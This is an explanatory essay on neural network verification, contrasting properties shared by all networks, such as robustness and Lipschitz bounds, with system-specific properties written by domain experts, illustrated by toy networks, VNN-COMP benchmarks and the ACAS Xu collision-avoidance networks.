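# Deciding what to verify in safety-critical deep learning: shared properties, system-specific properties and the role of domain experts

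## Neural network verification and the two kinds of property

Neural network verification aims to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input within a stated range. It grew out of program verification, which dates back to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials was correct. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the first translation of a neural network into logical constraints for verification to a 2010 paper by Pulina and Tacchella. Research groups have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The 2026 round included thirteen tools, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The networks to be verified perform tasks such as estimating how long a mechanical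 part will last, recognising traffic signs and predicting power flows in an electricity grid, and one of them has 138 million parameters.

A *verifier*, the program that does the proving, needs someone to give it a precise statement, or property, to prove. Some properties make sense for any network, for example that a tiny change in the input should not cause a large change in the output. Others make sense only for one aircraft or one power grid, and writing them requires some knowledge of aircraft or power grids. Albarghouthi agrees with those in the field who think that stating the right properties is harder than proving them.

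### What a trained network computes

A neural network is a function that maps one list of numbers to another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. The output might be a single estimate, or a score for each possible label, in which case the network assigns the label with the highest score. Layers of nodes compute the output from the input. Each node multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple activation function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero.

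Training adjusts a network's weights over many passes through a collection of examples until the outputs fit the examples well. The weights then stay fixed, and the network is ordinary arithmetic. All of it is open to inspection, but it is too complicated to understand by reading except in tiny cases. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU nodes and one output. The first has weights of 1, −1 and 0 and returns the larger of its two inputs, which a few lines of algebra confirm. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13 and returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It seems to approximate the same function, but a glance at the weights does not show how large the errors are or where they occur.

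An even smaller network is enough to show how a proof works. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and three lines of arithmetic:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y  = h1 − h2
```

For the inputs (0.5, 0.5), h1 is 1.0, h2 is 0 and y is 1.0. For (0.9, 0.3), h1 is 1.2, h2 is 0.6 and y is 0.6.

### Testing, proving and the three possible answers

The obvious way to gain confidence in a network is to test it by running it on some inputs and comparing the outputs with what they should be. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, treat testing as a complement to proof. Testing takes less computing time and works on larger networks, but it can't guarantee how the network will behave on untested inputs. Suppose the toy network must satisfy the requirement that moving each input by at most 0.1 from (0.5, 0.5)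 moves y by at most 0.1. An engineer tries (0.4, 0.5), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6) and gets 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which all pass. But the network doesn't meet the requirement, because (0.5, 0.4) gives 0.8, a change of 0.2.

Verification replaces the list of trial inputs with a range. The usual form of a property, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, present it, is

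> for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

Here f is the network. The *precondition* P determines which inputs the property covers, and the *postcondition* Q is the condition the output must meet for those inputs. A *property* is either true or false of a given network, and a *specification* is the set of all properties the network must have.

A *query* pairs one network with one property. A verifier can prove the property, return a *counterexample* (an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition), or run out of time. The scoring in VNN-COMP gives an idea of how the field values these results: ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, zero for a timeout and minus 150 for a wrong answer. Verifiers can time out because each ReLU node either passes its input through or returns zero, so in the worst case the number of combinations to check doubles with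 every node.

Checking "for all x" directly would mean testing infinitely many inputs, so the verifier looks instead for an x that makes P true and Q false. One such input refutes the property, and if none exists, the property holds for every input that P covers. A set of conditions is *satisfiable* if some assignment of values meets them all and *unsatisfiable* if none does, so a result of "unsatisfiable" means that the tool has proved the property. This approach also lets verifiers use techniques from general-purpose satisfiability solvers, which computer scientists have been refining for decades.

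One fault Cordeiro and colleagues find in VNN-LIB, the standard language for neural network verification queries, is that users have to negate a property by hand before encoding it. To check whether an image keeps its label, for instance, the user has to write that the network gives it a different one.

Many verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony et al., 2026) points out that a proof about the exact function may therefore not hold for the rounded one. The new version of the language requires each specification to declare a number type, and a tool may assume exact arithmetic only if the specification explicitly permits it. Rounding also affects counterexamples, so the organisers of the 2026 competition ran every reported one through a fixed reference program and required the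 input to meet the precondition exactly, with no allowance for rounding.

### A proof by hand

The toy network is small enough for a reader to play the verifier's part with pencil and paper. Both inputs are at least 0, so x1 + x2 is never negative, the ReLU in h1 never changes anything, and h1 is simply x1 + x2. The ReLU in h2 does matter, and it splits the inputs into two cases:

- if x1 ≤ x2, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2;
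- if x1 > x2, then h2 = x1 − x2 and y = 2 · x2.

One property to verify is that y lies between 0.8 and 1.2 whenever both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6. This is an instance of *local robustness*, which means that inputs within a small distance of one given input receive nearly the same output, or the same label. A violation would be a pair of inputs in that range with y below 0.8 or above 1.2. Where x1 ≤ x2, y is the sum of two numbers between 0.4 and 0.6, so it must lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Where x1 > x2, y is twice one such number, so the same limits apply. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the range, and neither contains a violation, so the search is unsatisfiable.

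If the postcondition is narrowed to the interval from 0.9 to 1.1, the input (0.6, 0.6) is a counterexample because its output is 1.2. Around (0.5, 0.5), the network is robust for an output tolerance of 0.2 but not 0.1, and the arithmetic does not determine which tolerance is needed.

The two formulas determine how y changes with x1, but not whether y ought to rise with x1. With x2 fixed, y rises with x1 until x1 reaches x2 and then stays constant, so raising x1 never lowers y. This is the usual form of *monotonicity*, and a verifier would prove it. A stricter form, which requires a higher x1 to always give a higher y, is false because when x2 is 0.3, y is 0.6 whether x1 is 0.5 or 0.9.

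Whether y should behave in either way depends on what x1 and y represent. If x1 is an applicant's income and y is a credit score, it seems right to require that raising x1 never lowers y. But if x1 is the distance to an obstacle and y is the braking force, the sensible requirement is that raising x1 never raises y. The network violates this requirement, since with x2 at 0.5, raising x1 from 0.2 to 0.4 raises y from 0.7 to 0.9. The monotonicity theorem is still true, but a car using this network would be dangerous because it could brake harder when an obstacle is farther away.

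### The precedent in ordinary software

Software engineers have long made a similar distinction between requirements that many programs share and requirements specific to one system. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, calls the first kind *implicit* and the second *explicit*. Implicit requirements come from the programming language or its environment. For example, a program may read only from a file it has already opened. It also must not follow ("dereference") a null pointer, which is a variable meant to hold the address of data in memory but holding none. Once someone has formulated these requirements, every later project can use them. Explicit requirements, such as the rule that a transfer must not overdraw an account, are not part of any programming language, so the system's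 developers have to write them before verification can begin.

The same division applies to properties of neural networks. A *shared property* is one that anyone can specify for any network of a given type without knowing what the network is for. A *system-specific property* is one whose content depends on what the inputs and outputs mean in a particular application.

In 2020 Devanbu and colleagues thought it would be a key advance to find a property that neural networks should satisfy in the way that programs should never follow a null pointer. The usual candidate is robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change its label, but it fits imperfectly. Following a null pointer is always a fault, whereas a classifier has to change its label somewhere, and near that boundary some small changes to the input will change the label. The workshop report argues that if every input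 had to share its label with all inputs within some fixed distance, one could move from any input to any other in short steps without the label changing, so the network could give only one label. Engineers therefore check robustness around chosen inputs, and how much this achieves is disputed.

Explicit requirements are harder to write for networks than for ordinary programs, because people train networks for tasks whose rules they cannot write down. A full definition of "this image contains a pedestrian" would have to cover distance, orientation, occlusion and the natural variety of human shapes and poses, and the workshop report accepts that such networks are "inherently unspecifiable" if one wants a complete specification. Bollig observes that if we had such a definition for dogs and cats, we would probably not need the network. Developers can still write partial specifications, which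 are properties that a correct network must have but that do not guarantee correctness. Devanbu and colleagues give the example of a maximum steering angle for a driving network.

The power-grid networks in VNN-COMP 2026 have a longer list of properties. They predict how to run a grid under a given demand, and Ladner and colleagues describe four kinds of limit on the predictions. The power at each junction must balance, each line must stay within its flow limits, each generator within its output range and each voltage within its bounds, all to within a tolerance. These limits come from physics and the equipment's ratings, and can't be recovered from the network's weights.

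### Two ways of sorting properties

In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) collected the properties stated or implied in the research literature and sorted them by meaning into eleven classes, which they note overlap. Cordeiro and colleagues use three classes, and only they sort partly by how much one must know about the application. The last column of the table applies that criterion to every class.

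| Source | Class | What a property of this class requires | What one must know about the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seshia and colleagues | System-level | The whole machine behaves acceptably; a car, say, keeps a minimum distance from obstacles while it moves | Nearly everything: what the system is for and what counts as harm |
| | Input-output robustness | Small input changes leave the output nearly the same | Almost nothing beyond a distance and a tolerance |
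| | Input-output relations | Inputs that meet P give outputs that meet Q | Usually what every number in P and Q stands for |
| | Semantic invariance | Inputs with the same meaning get the same output, such as a car shifted or enlarged within the picture | Which changes preserve the meaning |
| | Monotonicity | A higher input never gives a lower output | Which input, and in which direction |
| | Fairness | Sensitive attributes do not sway the decision | Which attributes, and which idea of fairness |
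| | Distributional assumptions | Inputs in use resemble those in training | Where the inputs will come from |
| | Coverage criteria | Tests exercise enough of the network's behaviour | Nothing, if the criterion counts active nodes; more, if it counts situations |
| | Temporal | Outputs obey rules about order and timing | Which sequences of events are acceptable |
| | Learning algorithms | The training program itself is free of errors | Nothing |
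| | Bridging system and component | Scenes with similar features get similar outputs | Which features of a scene matter, and how they turn into raw inputs |
| Cordeiro and colleagues | Geometric | Outputs stay stable near known data, or two networks agree there | Almost nothing beyond a tolerance |
| | Hyper-properties | Such guarantees hold for any input, near the data or not | Almost nothing beyond a tolerance |
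| | Domain-specific | Given ranges of input lead to admissible outputs, as in the rules that engineers wrote for an aircraft collision-avoidance network | What each input and output means, and which values are safe |

The two papers use the word "hyperproperty" differently. Cordeiro and colleagues use it for a guarantee that covers all inputs instead of only those near the data. Seshia and colleagues use it for a property that no single run of a system can refute, because refuting it requires comparing two or more runs. Monotonicity is a hyperproperty in the second sense. A single output of 0.7 from the toy network can't show a violation, because a violation is a pair of inputs whose outputs are in the wrong order.

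A query about monotonicity has to involve the same network twice. The original VNN-LIB assumed one network with one input and one output, so people merged copies into a single larger network before verification. Roy and colleagues object that the merged network is not the one that anybody will deploy. In their version of VNN-LIB, a user can declare a second network equal to the first, which also lets a verifier reuse results from one copy for the other.

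### Forms that need filling in

Several entries in the table fall between "almost nothing" and "nearly everything", most clearly fairness and monotonicity. Their form is as general as that of robustness, but part of their content is specific to the system.

Bollig's formulation of fairness uses a set K of features that may legitimately affect a decision and a region R of inputs. It requires that any two inputs in R that agree on every feature in K receive the same label. The same formula applies to networks that grant loans and networks that sort job applications, but it doesn't specify K, and the result can depend on that choice alone. Suppose the toy network approves an application when y is at least 0.8, and R contains the inputs with x1 between 0.6 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.6. In this region, y is always 2 · x2. If x1 is the protected attribute, the network is fair, since x1 has no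 effect on the result. If x2 is the protected attribute, the network is unfair. An applicant with x2 at 0.3 scores 0.6 and is refused, while an otherwise identical applicant with x2 at 0.5 scores 1.0 and is approved. Deciding which case applies requires knowing what x1 and x2 record and making a legal or moral judgement about which of them may affect the decision.

Sometimes the choice is between definitions, not just values of K. Seshia and colleagues distinguish individual fairness, demographic parity and counterfactual versions of fairness. Individual fairness requires similar treatment of similar people. Demographic parity requires that the probability of a given outcome not depend on the sensitive attribute. The counterfactual versions rely on a model of causes. Because demographic parity is a statement about probabilities across a population, it does not fit the form "for all x, P(x)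 implies Q(f(x))".

Monotonicity requires less specification: an input, a direction, and a decision about ties. Seshia and colleagues use the example of a loan applicant whose income is higher, all else being equal. Albarghouthi suggests that house prices should not fall as floor area grows, and that the risk of surgical complications should not fall as the patient's age rises, while noting that the author is not a physician. Whether the risk never falls with age is a medical question, and a verifier can check either direction but cannot determine which is correct. Albarghouthi also says that whether equal outputs are acceptable depends on the problem domain, and the toy network passes or fails depending on that choice.

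Sometimes the definition of the task determines the direction of a monotonicity property. VNN-COMP 2026 included networks that predict how many records a database search will return, where a larger input has to give a larger estimate. The direction is less obvious for the networks that Collins Aerospace contributed, which estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. A script picks points at random from the test data and writes a monotonicity property around each, with shifts of between 5% and 20%, so one person can produce as many queries as the verifiers can process in the time available. Before the script could run, an engineer at the company presumably had to decide which way a given reading should move the estimate.

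## The view that properties shared by all networks go far enough

Developers have a good case for verifying only shared properties if system-specific ones require an engineer who knows the aircraft or the power grid. A robustness query needs an input, a distance and a tolerance, and a test dataset can supply thousands of inputs. Ladner and colleagues report that, for the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran a verifier on all 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers. Nobody had to study the images before running these 60,000 queries.

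Such queries also make it easy to compare verifiers, because their writers can adjust the difficulty. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark (a set of related queries) whose proposers removed every image for which an attack program found a counterexample or a basic method found a proof, then kept 100 of the remaining images for each network.

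The fault these queries test for is also real. Cordeiro and colleagues trace the subject to a paper by Szegedy and others, which showed that invisibly small changes to an image can change the label that even very accurate networks give it. Cordeiro and colleagues considered the problem unresolved in 2025. They argue that more data of the usual kind won't fix it, because robustness is a requirement on inputs that are not in the dataset.

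The fault can remain even after training designed to remove it. One of Kaulen's six networks, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel, labels 57.2% of the test images correctly. Its certified accuracy is 35.5%, meaning the verifier proved for that share of the images that the network gives the correct label under every such change. Timeouts account for 1.3 points of the gap, so for about a fifth of the images, the network labels the original correctly but mislabels a nearly identical version.

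Pei, Wang and colleagues also argue, in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, that developers should settle for properties that relate one output to another, because nobody can specify good driving completely. Their tools found thousands of errors by checking such properties, including some in commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft.

### The shared properties, defined

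The table defines several versions of robustness, where f and g are networks and d is a distance, usually the largest change in any single number (the L∞ distance). The radius ε limits how far the input may move, and the tolerance δ limits how far the output may move in response. The definition of local robustness comes from Cordeiro and colleagues. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) gives the next three. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the last two in words, and the formulas are one way of writing them.

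| Property | Formula | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness around x₀ | for all x: d(x, x₀) ≤ ε implies d(f(x), f(x₀)) ≤ δ | A jump in the output close to one chosen input |
| Global robustness | for all x, x′: d(x, x′) ≤ ε implies d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ | A jump in the output anywhere |
| Lipschitz continuity with constant K | for all x, x′: d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K · d(x, x′) | An output that changes more than K times as fast as the input |
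| Global robustness with a warning label | for all x, x′: d(x, x′) ≤ ε implies label(x) = label(x′), unless x or x′ receives the warning label | Two neighbouring inputs with different labels and no warning on either |
| Confidence-based robustness | for all x, x′: d(x, x′) ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ implies label(x) = label(x′) | A confident decision that a small change reverses |
| Equivalence of f and g | for all x in a region R: d(f(x), g(x)) ≤ δ, or f and g give x the same label | A replacement network that departs from the original |

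A classifier has to change its label somewhere, so inputs near the boundary between labels need separate treatment. The version with a warning label requires the network to mark these inputs with an extra label meaning "not robust here". The version with a confidence threshold leaves them out because the network is not confident about them.

The toy network satisfies several of these properties. Its output y equals x2 plus the smaller of x1 and x2. Moving both inputs by at most 0.1 moves each term by at most 0.1, so y moves by at most 0.2 from any starting point. The network is therefore globally robust for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, and Lipschitz continuous with K = 2. Suppose again that it approves a loan when y is at least 0.8, and take the distance between y and 0.8 as its confidence. With κ = 0.2 the network has confidence-based robustness, since no change of 0.1 can reverse the decision on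 an applicant who scores above 1.0 or below 0.6. With κ = 0.05 it does not, because lowering both inputs by 0.1 can turn an approved applicant at (0.45, 0.45), who scores 0.9, into a rejected one at (0.35, 0.35), who scores 0.7.

None of this required knowing what x1 and x2 are. But somebody had to pick ε, δ, K and κ.

### What the 2025 competition checked

VNN-COMP gives a rough picture of how far the field relies on shared properties. The 2025 round had 16 benchmarks in its regular track, for which at least half of the participating teams had to vote, and 9 in an extended track. Sorting them takes a rule, and the one used here goes by what the properties require:

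- *robustness*, if the label or output must stay the same, or nearly so, across a region around a known input;
- *application*, if at least some of the properties depend on what an output stands for;
- *test of verifiers*, if the proposers built or altered the networks mainly to challenge, compare or check the tools.

Kaulen and colleagues had no description for three of the benchmarks, which therefore stay unsorted.

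| Kind | Regular | Extended | Total | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6 | 4 | 10 | CIFAR100, CORA, Dist Shift, MetaRoom, safeNLP, TinyImageNet; Traffic Signs, VGGNet16, ViT, YOLO |
| Application | 6 | 2 | 8 | ACAS Xu, cersyve, cGAN, Collins RUL, LinearizeNN, NN4Sys; LSNC-ReLU, ml4acopf |
| Test of verifiers | 3 | 1 | 4 | SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, TLL Verify Bench; Relusplitter |
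| No description | 1 | 2 | 3 | MalBeWare; CCTSDB, Collins Aerospace |

The eight application benchmarks check the following:

- **ACAS Xu**: whether networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision give acceptable advice in ten kinds of encounter.
- **cersyve**: whether a network that marks the safe states of a controlled machine marks only states that meet the safety constraints, and whether the machine then stays among them.
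- **cGAN**: whether a generated picture of a vehicle ahead shows it at the requested distance.
- **Collins RUL**: whether estimates of a component's remaining life stay within an expected range for given sensor readings, along with robustness and monotonicity.
- **LinearizeNN**: whether a network that steers a taxiing aircraft stays close to a simpler linear model of itself.
- **NN4Sys**: whether networks used in databases and video streaming keep their errors within bounds and respond to larger inputs with larger outputs.
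- **LSNC-ReLU**: whether the controller of a simulated quadrotor drone is stable.
- **ml4acopf**: whether predictions for a power grid respect its physical and equipment limits.

Some of these placements are debatable. cGAN's proposers describe it as a test of robustness, and it is on the application side only because the numbers compared are distances to a vehicle. Collins RUL mixes the two kinds of property. MalBeWare probably tests robustness, since its smallest network is the same size as a malware classifier that Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues verified for robustness in *Case Study* (2024). If all three counted as robustness, the tally would be 13 to 6 instead of 10 to 8.

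Robustness leads more clearly when we count queries instead of benchmarks. The 2025 report has no query counts, but Ladner and colleagues list them for 2026, when all 25 benchmarks returned and five were added. By the same rule, 2,227 of the 3,618 queries (62%) test robustness and 684 (19%) test something about an application. One benchmark, safeNLP, supplies 1,080 of the robustness queries. We would expect such counts if robustness queries took almost no effort to produce, and they are little guide to how much each kind of query is worth.

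VNN-COMP also covers only part of the field. In the 2026 report on ARCH-COMP, a sister competition, Sasaki and co-authors explain that VNN-COMP concentrates on networks on their own, whereas their category deals with closed loops, in which a network acts on a machine and the machine's response becomes the network's next input. Closed-loop requirements concern the machine's behaviour, so including them in the count would probably shift it towards applications. Even within VNN-COMP, the researchers who propose benchmarks have wanted more than shared properties.

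### A robust network can still be useless

A network can be robust and still do nothing useful, which is one reason to verify more than robustness. A collision-avoidance network that output "clear of conflict" for every input would never prevent a collision, but it would be locally and globally robust for any radius. It would also be Lipschitz continuous with K = 0 and equivalent to any copy of itself.

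Defenders of shared properties can point to certified accuracy as a partial answer, since it counts an image only if the network's label is both correct and stable. This works where someone has labelled the data, as with photographs of animals. The labels then supply the application knowledge one example at a time, and the guarantee still covers only inputs within the radius around each example.

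### Choosing a radius and a distance

The radius should reflect the changes that a network will meet in use, but in the competition it often doesn't. The traffic-sign benchmark uses five radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15) for each test image, and its description doesn't connect any of them to road conditions. In the power-grid benchmark, both the size of the input change and the permitted violation were set by checking whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. That is a sensible way to make a query hard, but it doesn't establish how large a violation a grid can tolerate.

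Training for a larger radius tends to lower accuracy. Kaulen's network trained for changes of up to 2 brightness levels labels 83.5% of test images correctly, while the figure is 57.2% for the network with the same architecture trained for changes of up to 8 levels. A verifier cannot determine whether protection against the larger changes is worth losing 26 percentage points of accuracy, because that depends on who might tamper with the images and how much harm a mistake would do.

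Choosing how to measure distance can take even more knowledge. Robinette and colleagues verified classifiers that sort software into harmful and harmless using 2,381 features of each file. Some features are counts that run into the billions, some are categories such as the type of machine, and five are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the file has a debug section. A single radius makes little sense for all of these, because a change of 0.1 is negligible for a file size but impossible for a yes-or-no feature. The researchers therefore chose the permitted changes according to the type of feature. Their 1,200 queries combine 100 files, four feature types and three sizes of change.

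They also verified classifiers that treat a program as a greyscale image, with each byte setting the brightness of one pixel. The usual reason for choosing a radius of 1 or 2 brightness levels, that nobody would notice such a change in a photograph, does not apply to programs. Changing a program's bytes even slightly may change its instructions or stop it from running.

Text has no natural measure of distance either. safeNLP contains classifiers meant to recognise medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. Its proposers reworded each sentence in ways intended to preserve its meaning, converted the reworded sentences to lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing them. The property requires the classifier to give every point in the box the same label. What it requires therefore depends on which rewordings the proposers accepted as having the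 same meaning.

Pixel distance works best for photographs, but even there a small radius excludes most of the changes that occur in camera images. A proof of robustness to changes of up to 8 levels per pixel doesn't cover a picture brightened by 20 levels, because every pixel changes by 20. It also doesn't cover a picture in which a sign is tilted by a few degrees, because the sign's edges move and some pixels change from nearly black to nearly white.

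Enlarging the radius until it includes the tilted sign does not work either. At a radius of 128 levels, the region around every photograph contains the same uniform grey rectangle, since no pixel is more than 128 levels from mid-grey. A network that was robust at that radius around both a stop sign and a speed limit sign would have to give the rectangle both labels. In pixel distance, a photograph is closer to a blank image than to the same scene seen from a slight angle. Some researchers avoid pixel distance by grouping inputs that activate the same nodes.

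### Which inputs occur

Verifying a network on all possible inputs has the opposite problem. Most arrangements of pixels look like random noise that no camera will produce. Cordeiro and colleagues write that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs that the network will never encounter in normal operation. A specification should cover the *data manifold*, their term for the inputs that do occur, but in most cases nobody has an exact mathematical definition of it.

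The common substitute is to draw a small region around each known input and combine the regions. They include images with faint noise patterns that might never arise except through an attack, and they leave out ordinary scenes that don't resemble anything in the dataset. Boetius and Leue stress the omissions. They think a network in use is highly likely to meet inputs far from all known ones, where local robustness gives no guarantee.

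Their global properties close that gap but again require robustness on static. The warning label is one compromise, because a network doesn't have to be robust on meaningless inputs that it labels with a warning. The network could still attach the warning to a pedestrian, so a further property would have to specify where warnings are acceptable.

Other researchers train a second network to generate realistic inputs and verify the two networks together. In the Dist Shift benchmark, a generator slants an image of a handwritten digit, and the verifier searches over the generator's few controls instead of over the pixels. LinearizeNN does something similar for views of a taxiway, with two inputs for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the surroundings. The proof covers the pictures the generator can produce. Somebody who knows the camera and the taxiway has to judge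 whether those are the pictures the camera will take.

The gap is easier to see where physical laws determine which inputs are possible. The power-grid benchmark starts from a pattern of demand with a known workable solution and varies it. The variations do not exactly match physical laws, as the benchmark's proposers acknowledge. A counterexample might therefore be a pattern of demand that no grid will experience, and only someone who understands grids can tell whether it matters.

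### Robustness over meaningful changes

Supporters of shared properties can reply that the trouble lies with pixel distance and not with robustness. Instead of limiting how far each pixel moves, one can name a change T, such as rotation, and a range for its strength t:

> for all t between a and b, label(T(x, t)) = label(x).

Pei and colleagues built five tools around properties of this kind. Together they handle ordinary small perturbations, blurring, contrast, brightness, objects that block part of the view, geometric changes such as rotation, and weather. Similar properties apply to inputs other than images. Background noise should not change a speech recogniser's transcript, and changing the number of authors listed in a malicious PDF should not cause the file to be classified as harmless.

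Verification is still possible in this form. An image can be rotated by infinitely many angles, but only finitely many different images can result, because pixels lie on a grid and have whole-number brightness. VeriVis, one of the five tools, uses this fact to check every case. For an image of n pixels, at most n³ angles cover all possible rotations. That is about 482 million angles for a 28-by-28 image, though checking a range of a few degrees requires only some of them.

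This is a real improvement, and it answers the complaint about tilted signs, but someone now has to choose T, a and b. Pei and colleagues give the example that rotating an image should never change its classification. That holds for a photograph of a cat, but rotating a sign by half a turn makes a left arrow point right. Reflection, which is also on their list, does the same. In practice they would limit the rotation, and they mention five degrees, but the right limit depends on how firmly the camera is mounted and how crooked road signs get.

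The output needs similar care. For driving networks, the tool DeepTest adds fog or rain to a road scene and requires the steering angle to stay about the same. This is reasonable for steering but would be a bad requirement for speed, since a careful driver slows down in fog. Even for steering, more than one angle is safe, so requiring an exact match would produce false alarms. DeepTest accepts an angle if its squared error, measured against a human label, is at most λ times the network's average squared error on unaltered scenes. A small λ flags harmless differences and a large one misses dangerous ones, and the formula doesn't determine what λ should be.

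Some meaningful changes to an image have no good formula. Pei and colleagues say that weather is hard to represent mathematically without strong assumptions, so their tools lay a picture of rain or fog over the scene. Passing such a test shows that a network tolerates the overlay, but not necessarily real weather. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, has better geometry because it uses a detailed three-dimensional scan to compute how each pixel changes as the camera moves. However, its movements are tiny, for example 0.01 mm and 0.00025°, and a robot's camera will shake more than that.

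Applying a shared property to a particular system often takes only modest domain knowledge. Any driver can confirm that a stop sign tilted by five degrees is still a stop sign, and once someone writes this rule down, a program can apply it to every sign in a dataset. Other cases need a specialist. Pei and colleagues want a malware detector to give the same answer when an attacker disguises a program without changing the harm it does, and a malware analyst has to identify which disguises meet that condition.

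## The view that experts must state the properties of each system

An analyst who decides which disguises leave a program harmful is completing a shared property. Many researchers think that some systems also need whole properties written by people who know the application. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) write that working out what a larger system needs from its network will usually take "deep expertise in the problem domain".

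The case for this view rests on three claims:

- Engineers train networks for tasks where they have examples but no known procedure, so no complete specification exists to copy.
- A property inferred from the training data or the finished network will repeat their errors, so properties need an independent source.
- The seriousness of an error depends on the harm it does in use, and neither the data nor the weights contain that information.

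If all of this is true, someone who knows how people will use the system must state its properties, and those properties can describe only part of what it should do. The field's oldest benchmark, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, provides a test of each claim.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tells one aircraft (the "ownship") how to turn when another (the "intruder") comes near. Its designers used optimisation to compute the advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified 45 small networks that could replace the table and need less than 3 megabytes.

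Each network has five inputs: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left and weak right (turns of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. There is a separate network for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which takes nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. Every network has 300 ReLU nodes in six layers.

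Cordeiro and colleagues say that the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties for these networks. The original paper has ten and defines each in an appendix. Two of its five authors, Julian and Kochenderfer, had already worked on replacing the table with a network, so experts on the system and specialists in verification wrote the paper together.

| | Property in words | Networks | Result in 2017 | Hours |
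|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant and much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 109.6 |
| 2 | Same encounter: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23.0 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and closing: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, flying the same way but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs | 3.5 |
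| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proof | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proof | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | Proof | 27.7 |
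| 10 | Intruder far away after strong left: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proof | 5.5 |

The verifier, also called Reluplex, answered 166 of the 171 queries in about ten days of running time. Later tools have settled the rest. *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, an example from MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, includes proofs of property 1 for all 45 networks. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) report in *The CAISAR Platform* that the verifier nnenum found a counterexample to property 7 in two minutes.

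The verifier needs a range for every input. These are the ranges for three of the properties, with angles in radians measured anticlockwise:

| Input | Property 3 | Property 5 | Property 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (feet) | 1,500 to 1,800 | 250 to 400 | 0 to 60,760 |
| Angle to the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.2 to 0.4 | −π to π |
| Intruder's relative heading | 3.10 or more | −π to −π + 0.005 | −π to π |
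| Ownship's speed (feet per second) | 980 or more | 100 to 400 | 100 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 960 or more | 0 to 400 | 0 to 1,200 |
| Required output | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | Strong right has the lowest score | Neither strong turn has the lowest score |

Property 7 covers every input its network can receive, while Property 3 covers about one forty-millionth of the input space by volume. Real encounters are not spread evenly over that space, so volume is a poor guide to importance, but it gives an idea of how little a partial specification can cover.

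### A closer look at property 3

Proving Property 3 does not seem to rule out head-on collisions. Its input ranges place the aircraft at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. If the ownship began a strong turn at once, it would move about 22 feet sideways in that time. Advising "clear of conflict" here would be badly wrong, but a network that never does so may still warn too late. NNV's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for another verifier, nevertheless describes a proof of the property as "exactly what we need for collision avoidance safety". Showing that the aircraft avoid each other requires verifying ACAS Xu in closed loop.

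The ranges also leave out half of the head-on encounters. A relative heading of 3.10 or more means that the intruder is flying within about 2.4 degrees of the opposite direction, but only on one side. The property omits the mirror-image headings, from −π to −3.10, which are just as dangerous.

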